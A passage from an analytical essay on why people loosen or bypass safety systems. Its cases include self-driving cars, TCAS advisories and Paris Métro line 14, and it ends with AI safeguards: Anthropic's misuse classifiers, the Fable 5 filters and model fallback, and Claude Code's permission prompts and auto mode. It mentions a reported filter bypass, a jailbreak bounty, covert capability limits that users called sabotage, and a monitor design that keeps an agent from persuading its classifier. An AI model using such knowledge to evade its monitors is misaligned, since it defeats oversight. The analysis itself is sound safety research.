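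Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

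The NTSB found that Uber's own braking system was in some respects weaker than the one it replaced. Uber had also reduced the human backup. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. By the time it resumed nine months later, in December 2018, it had fixed the incompatibility by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system had priority. Volvo's emergency braking could then stay on.

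Uber had also gradually removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber put a second employee back in each car and used a camera to check whether the one in the driver's seat was watching the road.

Uber reported that false alarms had not increased. If that held in general, the delay had been unnecessary, at least with the improved software. But the new tests were run on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45 before the crash. A car braking from 25 stops in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45, so fewer situations call for emergency braking. The tests could not show whether false alarms would have returned at the old speed.

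### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's driverless taxis had a reputation in San Francisco for excessive caution. The reporter Katherine Bindley told NPR that if a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other car go (*Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025). One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car.

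By autumn 2025 people in San Francisco had noticed a change in how Waymo's cars drove. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary" for expanding in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

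Waymo therefore had a commercial reason to loosen the behaviour, which was to please impatient passengers. It could also argue that the change would help traffic in general, because a car that waits too long obstructs people who never chose to use it.

A deliberate change in driving style explains some of the behaviour in Bindley's article better than the rest. One such change, according to Ludwick, is that Waymos now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would, because the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against blocking traffic. Other observations fit a new style too. A Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, another accelerated as soon as a pedestrian was no longer in front of it, and passengers reported that the cars passed closer to obstacles than before.

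Other incidents are less clearly linked to assertive driving. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn beneath a sign forbidding it, but a mapping error or a missed sign could explain that just as well. Assertiveness is a poor explanation for a lane change without a signal, since signalling doesn't slow the car down. A Waymo also killed a well-known neighbourhood cat, but the article doesn't describe how, so readers can't tell whether a more cautious car would have stopped.

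Some residents reported that Waymos rolled through stop signs. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop, and Bindley told NPR that the company denied intentionally making them bend rules. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents. All of these accounts are anecdotal, and the publicity may have led people to notice violations they would once have ignored.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin reported at least 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses that autumn, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. In December Waymo issued a recall, which it carried out by updating the cars'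 software.

These violations are more serious than a missed turn signal, because children may be crossing in front of the bus. The new driving style may have contributed, since software that makes a car go around stopped trucks could also make it go around a stopped bus. But even a very cautious car could commit the same violation if its software failed to recognise the lights or the stop sign. Waymo could test these explanations by replaying the incidents with its earlier software and checking whether the car would have waited.

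### The safety record since the change

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%. The company has published these comparisons regularly:

| Data up to | Miles driven | Injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Serious or fatal injury crashes |
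|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | not given | 79% fewer | 91% fewer |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 82% fewer | 83% fewer | 92% fewer |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| June 2026 | over 270 million | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The figures for June 2025 come from a report by EVMagz, and those for March 2026 from Waymo (2026).

Each row includes all earlier miles, so a recent deterioration could be hard to see. But the first half of 2026, when the reports of assertive driving were already several months old, can be estimated separately. Up to December 2025, Waymo counted 544 fewer injury crashes than expected. The difference between 841 and 544 implies roughly 60 injury crashes over the next 100 million miles, compared with about 360 for human drivers, which is again a reduction of a little over 80%. The implied number of crashes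 with serious or fatal injuries stayed at three.

These estimates show no sign that the cars became more dangerous, though they come from rounded percentages and the later figures add Atlanta. A moderate change could still be hidden by chance. At about 70 injury crashes per 100 million miles, chance alone could make the rates for two periods of that mileage differ by about a third. In San Francisco, where Waymo gave its reason for the change, the cars drove about 29 million miles in the first half of 2026. At the earlier rate of 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, that would mean only about 22 crashes, so the rate would have to rise by more than half to be distinguishable from chance.

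Independent studies mostly cover the years when Waymo's cars drove cautiously. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examines about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

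Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco up to December 2025. The IIHS figure also includes crashes without injuries, and its researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in this standard may explain the low IIHS figure for San Francisco. The IIHS study supports Waymo's claim that its cars were safer than human drivers before the change, but it cannot show the effect of the change.

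### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, describes the incidents behind the decision. Six days earlier, three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. In San Francisco, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

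The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, then gradually resumed them from late July after making corrections. As of 18 November, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

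The suspension does not contradict the 82% figure, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. A car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still handle freeway construction zones badly. A regulator also has good reason to act before a collision if cars keep entering places where people are working.

The new driving style probably did not cause the construction incidents. California wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which suggests that the cars had trouble recognising the situation. The attempt to pass the patrol cars looks more like assertiveness, since the car treated a deliberate blockage as something to drive around. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025, so there is no earlier, more cautious period of freeway passenger service for comparison.

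### Did less caution raise or lower total harm?

Suppressing the brakes made the impact in the Tempe crash worse. It is harder to say whether it increased harm overall, because nobody has published how many needless stops it prevented or how many of those would have caused a rear-end crash. Uber's design is still difficult to defend, because it withheld hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, which was when the car was most likely to need it.

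For Waymo, less caution could have reduced harm in two ways. First, a car that hesitates less may be hit from behind less often, because it surprises the driver behind it less. Up to December 2025, rear-end collisions made up 57 of Waymo's roughly 120 injury crashes. The cars had only 44% fewer of these than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Streetsblog USA reports that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so in most of the 57 crashes the other driver presumably hit the Waymo.

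The larger possible benefit comes from replacing human drivers. Suppose people in a city drive 20 million miles, and cautious Waymos could drive half of those miles while assertive ones could drive all of them. Up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, and its benchmark for human drivers was 3.90. With cautious Waymos there would be about 46 injury crashes, 39 of them involving human drivers. With assertive Waymos driving every mile, there would be about 21, even if assertiveness raised their crash rate by half.

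This calculation assumes that every Waymo mile replaces a mile in an ordinary car. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and the cars drive empty between rides. The average is also a poor measure of who bears the risk. Cars passing closer to pedestrians could put them in more danger even if crashes across the city fell.

Better data could settle much of this. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, explaining that smaller groups would give less statistical certainty. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, warns that the software and vehicles change so often that data from past miles may not apply to the current cars. This is also a problem for insurers, because an update can change the risk in the middle of a policy. Sellers writes in *Robotaxi hooligans* that insurers will need incident rates for each software version.

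Waymo would learn most by running the old and new versions in the same neighbourhoods during the same weeks, with cars assigned to them at random. It could then compare injury crashes, traffic violations, hard braking by nearby drivers and the time its cars spend blocking the road. Because injury crashes are rare, the other measures would probably show a difference first.

A simple comparison of minor crashes before and after the change in driving style would be misleading, because federal reporting rules also changed. Waymo (2025) notes that they changed after 16 June 2025, shortly before people noticed the new driving style. The IIHS says that companies previously had to report even very slight damage.

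Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police statistics do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. If a driver swerves to avoid an assertive Waymo and hits a parked car, or two other cars collide behind a Waymo that has stopped needlessly, the crash does not count against Waymo. Researchers would need to count both kinds of crash to find out whether the new driving style reduced harm to everyone on the road.

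## What the cases share and where they differ

Mobileye's following distances and the terminal conditions of predictive control both come with a mathematical proof, but neither has a clear record in daily use, unlike the train protection program on line 14 of the Paris Métro.

### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with no drivers. RATP, which runs the Métro, had stopped relying on tests alone after trouble with an earlier control system. In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2016) reports that the earlier system behaved unsafely in track trials after it had finished validation. Experts tried to prove the program correct by hand and found bugs that the tests had missed. RATP then paid to develop a proof tool and, in 1995, required its supplier to use the B method for line 14. In this method, engineers specify mathematically what the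 program must do, turn that into code in small steps, and prove that each step agrees with the one before.

The engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of mathematical models and generated 86,000 lines of code from them. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007), nobody found a bug after the proofs, in testing or in service, and the software was still at version 1.0 nine years after the line opened. That paper comes from the vendor of the proof tool, but Bonvoisin, who works for the operator, also reports that the software never needed modification.

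The proof covered only the railway's software. Bonvoisin says safety-critical software is almost mastered but complete systems are far from it.

The original system ran for 25 years. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* says the replacement carried its first passengers in February 2024, as part of a project that doubled the line's length and let trains run 85 seconds apart. Lost capacity therefore played some part in the decision to replace it, though a system of that age was due for renewal anyway. It is less clear whether the guarantee survived. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software originally developed with the B method "continues to guarantee" the line's safety, but CLEARSY sells the proof tool. Siemens Mobility says it replaced the old automation and does not mention a proof of the new software.

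The setting made it easier to keep a cautious controller. There is no driver on board who might get annoyed with the system and switch it off. The trains have the track to themselves, so no other vehicle moves into the gap in front of them. They are also much more alike than American freight trains. RATP can also build the safety margins into the timetable. Passengers then wait slightly longer for each train, which they are much less likely to notice than an unexpected stop.

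However, a proved controller can also be installed on an existing line. RATP also automated line 1 while it stayed open, running manual and automatic trains together for a time. CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1* says that Siemens developed that control system with the B method too. Proof isn't always easy for railways, either. *Observations on formal safety analysis in practice* (Huhn and Milius, 2014) reports that the complexity of just two medium-sized level-crossing controllers caused intense problems, although the analysis eventually succeeded.

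Even after this success, RATP could not require the B method for other lines. European procurement rules prevented it from naming B as the only option, and the railway software standard recommended proof but also accepted testing. Some suppliers chose methods without a proof, so competition rules, rather than caution, threatened the guarantee. RATP responded by doing its own proofs of properties of the suppliers' finished software. Bonvoisin reports that every such check found unsafe bugs that earlier validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with proofs cut the work by roughly a quarter.

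### Collision advisories that pilots don't follow

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tells the crew to climb, descend or level off if another aircraft is about to pass too close. Pilots must obey these advisories at once, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise, as Switzerland's aviation office notes in *Resolution advisories* (2025). But pilots usually have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, so a pilot who disagrees with an advisory can ignore it.

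In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, checked how often this happens, using a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They could assess most of the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds.

| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Method that allows for reaction time |
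|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The second method is fairer. Pilots are allowed 5 seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who did everything right would narrowly fail the strict test. The strict test also counted an aircraft as going the wrong way if it had been told to level off and was still climbing after 8 seconds, even if the pilot had already begun to level off.

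With the fairer method, pilots correctly followed 62% to 69% of advisories to level off, but only about 30% of those to climb and 34% of those to descend. Of 38 crews in level flight who received an advisory to climb or descend, two followed it correctly and 24 showed no measurable response.

Pilots' compliance seems to depend at least partly on whether an advisory matches what they already planned to do. An advisory to level off typically goes to an aircraft that is approaching its assigned altitude quickly while another flies at the next level. Many such aircraft would have levelled off anyway, so these advisories are probably the least necessary. If false alarms alone explained non-compliance, pilots would ignore them most often. But they are also the easiest to obey, because the pilots were already about to level off.

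The radar study did not investigate why crews failed to follow advisories. The poster *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives reasons from a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA. The most common, accounting for 45% of cases, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. But Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitudes too, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. Pilots may also not realise that they responded too weakly. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that only about 15% of those who had received an advisory in the previous five years recalled one that the crew did not follow.

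### The cases side by side

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Who bore the cost of caution | Who could switch it off or change it | Required by law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory door interlocks | Certified | Workers, employer | Workers, by tampering | Yes, in Europe | Bypassed on an estimated 27% of machines |
| Interlocks at Formosa and Bayer | Engineered, no proof | Operators | Operators | A standard recommends them | Bypassed before fatal explosions |
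| Robots that slow near people | Certified | Factory owner | Owner, integrator | Protection is, this method isn't | Unclear; many robots stand behind fences |
| Terminal conditions in predictive control | Proved for a model | Plant owner | Vendor, owner | No | Never adopted |
| Automatic train braking in the US | Certified | Railways, passengers | Crew, at a penalty | Yes | Kept, with a smaller margin |
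| Auto GCAS | Tested, no proof | Pilots | Pilots | No | Kept |
| TCAS advisories | Certified | Pilots | Pilots, by not complying | Yes | Kept on board, often not followed correctly |
| RSS following distances | Proved for a model | Passengers, other drivers | Developer | No | Unclear |
| Emergency braking in Uber's test cars | None | Uber, drivers behind | Uber | No | Loosened, then restored after a death |
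| Waymo's hesitant driving | None | Passengers, other drivers | Waymo | No | Loosened |
| Line 14 software | Proved | Operator, passengers | Operator | Proof is not | Kept for 25 years |

The strength of a controller's guarantee does not predict whether people will adopt it and keep using it. Line 14's operators kept a proved controller, refineries declined one, and pilots kept Auto GCAS, which has no proof.

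A legal requirement is also a poor predictor of whether a safety system will take effect. American automatic train braking (PTC), factory interlocks and TCAS are all compulsory, but only PTC reliably takes effect. It applies the brakes itself, and disabling it usually means a slower journey. Workers can bypass an interlock when no inspector is watching, and a pilot's weak response to TCAS may go unnoticed unless someone analyses the flight data.

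A more informative difference is whether the people who suffer from a controller's caution can remove it. At the two chemical plants, they could and did. Line 14's passengers cannot, and train crews face consequences if they do. Auto GCAS is the exception because its designers made it intervene so late that pilots had little reason to switch it off.

How a safeguard weakens also depends on who is weakening it. Workers at a machine can rarely change its settings, so they can usually only accept the safeguard or bypass it completely. Owners and developers have engineers who can loosen it by degrees, as the railways and Waymo did, or they can decline to buy it.

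### Do false alarms explain it?

Human-factors researchers have long studied why people stop using automation. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways automation goes wrong, including misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (neglecting or underusing it). They say false alarms commonly cause disuse. Designers often cause these false alarms by ignoring how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

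Experiments support the link. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft while performing a tracking task similar to flying. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less and did better at the tracking task, so ignoring alerts had an immediate benefit.

People at work do not always respond this way. The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore true alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in radar data on 495 alerts that warned American controllers of possible mid-air conflicts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts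 left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

One explanation is that controllers could see the traffic for themselves, so they recognised false alerts quickly, and that an alert did not stop them from working. A fitter faced with a guard door has neither advantage. But the result has limits. The study covered only five centres, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on the same research. All five had a substantial rate of false alerts, so the study could not compare them with a centre that had almost none. Controllers also complied less with alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise, which is when an alert is most useful.

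Elsewhere the alerts are much worse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. The American data give no reason to think that controllers would keep responding promptly if that many alerts were false. Estimates also depend on how a nuisance alert is defined. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) classified 62% of alerts for conflicts between aircraft en route and 91% of low-altitude alerts as nuisances, based partly on whether and when controllers responded. An accurate alert about a problem that the controller had already solved could therefore count as a nuisance.

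An explanation based on false interventions fits Auto GCAS, Uber's braking delay and the silenced terrain warnings well, but it fits factory interlocks less well. The danger there is real, and a worker who bypasses a guard to watch a cutting tool does so because the door is in the way, not out of frustration with false alarms.

### Other explanations

Lost output explains most of the owners' decisions. It was one reason for shrinking braking margins on American railways and for making Waymo's cars more assertive, and integrators complain about it in robot cells. It does not explain the operator's mistake at Formosa.

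Distrust can lead people to reject automation outright. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites earlier research in which some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers for this reason. Distrust is harder to separate from the other causes because false alarms also create it. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) adds that people rarely see a system for rare emergencies work correctly, so they have little chance to learn to trust it. Pilots may also trust the system but think they have information it lacks, for instance because they have heard the other crew on the radio.

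In a simulator study of parallel approaches that Pritchett and Hansman cite, subjects did not comply with a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches, and aircraft came too close more often as a result. In their next experiment, they displayed the rule behind the alerts. With one of two alert rules, subjects reacted significantly closer to the time of the alert. With the other, more effective rule, the improvement was not statistically significant. This experiment had only 12 subjects, none of them airline pilots, but it suggests that designers can reduce some disagreement without making the system less cautious. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow them.

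Other failures involved overreliance rather than distrust. Some train crews apparently treated PTC's speed limit as sufficient, and Uber's operator watched her phone. Parasuraman and Riley would call this misuse. A safeguard that rarely interrupts people may avoid disuse but still encourage misuse.

Poor design for maintenance best explains the factory cases, and Bayer's weak heater was a similar problem. But it explains little about the car and aircraft cases, where people weaken safeguards during normal operation.

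Weak management helps explain why bypasses last. In the DGUV survey, the estimated share of machines with a permanent bypass was 10.9% where superiors tolerated bypassing and 5.7% where they did not. The difference was proportionally smaller for all bypasses, which makes sense if workers start bypassing because of the machine and managers decide whether the bypass stays. But good management does not always preserve caution, since the railway engineers who reduced the braking margin had measured the risk.

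Redundancy matters mainly for predictive control, where the stability proof guaranteed little that plants did not already have. Even Mayne concedes that some research does not address industry's needs well enough. One response is to fit the guarantee to the controllers that industry already has. *Design and Certification of Industrial Predictive Controllers*, a Cambridge thesis, develops ways to certify stability after a controller has been designed, without terminal conditions, much as RATP proved properties of software that its suppliers had already written.

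None of these explanations covers every row. In every case, though, someone found the safeguard's drawbacks larger than its apparent benefit and was able to act on that judgment. The drawback might be a lost minute, a blocked view or an unwanted manoeuvre. The benefit is hard to see because a day on which the safeguard prevents an accident looks like any other.

### How failures distort the picture

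The table is a biased sample. Federal investigators wrote about Formosa, Bayer and Uber because people died, and interlocks that stay connected don't get investigated.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 1,000 plants have the same interlock, 100 of them bypass it, and a bypass makes an explosion 20 times as likely. About 69% of the explosions would then happen at the 10% of plants with a bypass. Someone who read only the accident reports would conclude that most plants bypass their interlocks.

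Success stories have the opposite bias. Much of the evidence for line 14 comes from companies that sold the software or the proof tool, and the counts of pilots saved by Auto GCAS come from organisations that promoted it. A third group of cases leaves hardly any record, because there is usually no accident report or press release when a company decides not to buy a controller with a guarantee or quietly changes a setting.

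Sources that count ordinary use are therefore more valuable. The radar study covers a year of advisories, whatever happened afterwards, and confirms that poor compliance is common and not limited to accidents. The German survey is weaker evidence, but even its estimates imply that workers do not bypass the safeguards on nearly three-quarters of machines, and that most bypasses are temporary.

"Often abandoned" is therefore too strong as a general claim. There is good evidence that people often bypass certified safeguards that get in the way of a task, but they abandon them completely and permanently much less often. Both self-driving car companies loosened behaviour that was merely cautious, but we can infer little about the rest of the industry from two companies that attracted attention for their driving.

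The evidence is weakest for provably safe controllers in the strict sense. None of the three in the table is a documented case of a company installing a proved controller and later removing it because it was too cautious. There is clearer evidence that companies often do without a proof in the first place.

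## AI safeguards already in use: filters, permission prompts and restricted agents

If people mainly drop safeguards that noticeably restrict them and that they can remove, whether an AI safeguard stays in use should depend on who controls it. We can roughly check this with language models, because developers have measured the drawbacks of some of their safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs its misuse filters on its own servers, where users cannot switch them off. The permission prompts in its coding agent interrupt users, who can switch them off. CaMeL, a design that protects AI agents from malicious text, is optional for the companies that build agents, and it makes some tasks impossible. The earlier cases suggest that the filters will stay, users will bypass the prompts, and few companies will adopt CaMeL.

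### Constitutional Classifiers

A misuse filter stops a model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, language models trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they work like this:

1. Developers write a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what the model may discuss. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
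2. A language model writes example questions and answers on both sides of the line. Software translates and rephrases them to add variety.
3. Developers train two classifiers on the examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and keeps updating its estimate of whether the full answer will be harmful.
4. If either score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer.

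The threshold sets the safety margin. A lower one catches more attacks and refuses more harmless requests.

Anthropic first tuned a prototype for maximum protection and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total trying. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unfiltered model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

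A later version was much less restrictive. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, it blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. It raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The bounty hunters had not attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of attempts are little evidence of how well it would resist determined people. The 0.38-point increase is also a rough estimate, based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

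Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks limited the system's use. Their new version checks traffic in two stages. First, a probe screens everything, using very little computation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computation, and the system can refuse only after that second check. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some computing time but does not bother the user, so engineers can make the probe very sensitive.

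| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the previous generation refused only 0.073% in their own tests. Most of the apparent fall must come from earlier improvements or from differences in measurement. The saving in computation is much clearer. The rate of 5.1 weaknesses per million attempts is based on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and one more would have doubled it. Even so, the new system looks better than the previous generation on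 every measure.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker stand-in

In June 2026 Anthropic went back to a much larger safety margin because it judged that its new model, Claude Fable 5, could give serious help to hackers and to people developing biological weapons. According to Anthropic, the model's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. At launch, when a filter flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

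The arrangement resembles a Simplex system with the weaker model as the fallback controller. Nobody has proved that the fallback is safe, and Anthropic relies on it mainly because it can do less damage. False interventions also disrupt users less because they still get an answer from the weaker model. That probably helped Anthropic accept so many false interventions.

Interventions are much more common in some subjects than on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by two outside evaluators. Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, while Vals AI found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The model would have been of little use to a biologist, even though a novelist might never trigger the filter.

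Anthropic had also put some limits on Fable 5 without telling users when they applied. AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible within days. These users evidently wanted to know when the system had stepped in, even if it rarely did so by mistake. Fighter pilots similarly valued the chevrons that show when Auto GCAS is about to take over.

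Anthropic next made Fable 5's filters stricter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It considered the bypass minor because its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a stricter classifier before restoring the model on 1 July, accepting that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

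Anthropic later loosened its biology filter. At launch the filter blocked almost all biology questions, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model in testing. Users can now ask about symptoms and laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, but the weaker model still handles virology and toxicology.

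This was a loosening because the filter intervenes less, but it may not have reduced protection much if the new classifier is better at recognising harmless questions. Anthropic verified that the classifier still generally catches dangerous ones. The announcement doesn't give the share of dangerous requests missed by either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a smaller safety margin.

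The filters remain in place on the current model, Fable 5.2, and users cannot turn them off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Some vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted. Anthropic has also extended the automatic switch to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with narrower filters.

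So Anthropic kept the safeguard, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. The filters stayed partly because users couldn't remove them. Anthropic could have, and it presumably loses some business to false refusals. But it would also take much of the blame for a serious misuse, and the export controls had shown that a weakness in the filters could take the whole product off the market. The owner of a refinery had no comparable reason to want a stability proof.

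### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A bad command can delete work or publish a password. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published by Anthropic, calls this default "purposefully conservative" and adds that users could not start a large task and walk away.

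Many users stopped reading the prompts or turned them off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and gives more detail on how people avoided being asked:

- 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.
- 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.
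- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to cover almost anything.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, so they did object when a request seemed to deserve attention.

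Anthropic tested their attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. But the low stakes don't as easily explain why the refusal rate fell during a session. That decline fits the idea that people learn to click "approve" when they constantly see harmless prompts.

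These figures come from Anthropic, which was promoting a replacement for the prompts, and they cover only its own product. They are still unusually direct evidence of bypassing, because Anthropic could count sessions, while the German machine survey relied on what safety professionals remembered.

### Sandboxes and automatic approval

One alternative to prompts is a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. It protects them without relying on anyone to judge each command correctly. Anthropic calls it safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Programmers often need access to both. Anthropic does not report how many people use the sandbox, so its figures do not show whether people tried it and gave up.

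The company instead introduced auto mode, in which classifiers approve or block commands on the user's behalf. It works as follows:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
2. A fast classifier screens everything else and blocks whatever looks doubtful. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in tests.
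3. A slower classifier reconsiders the flagged actions, which brought false blocks down to 0.4%.
4. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

The classifiers see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something.

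Reducing false blocks meant missing more dangerous actions. The fast classifier alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions from real sessions, while the full system missed 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every command carefully.

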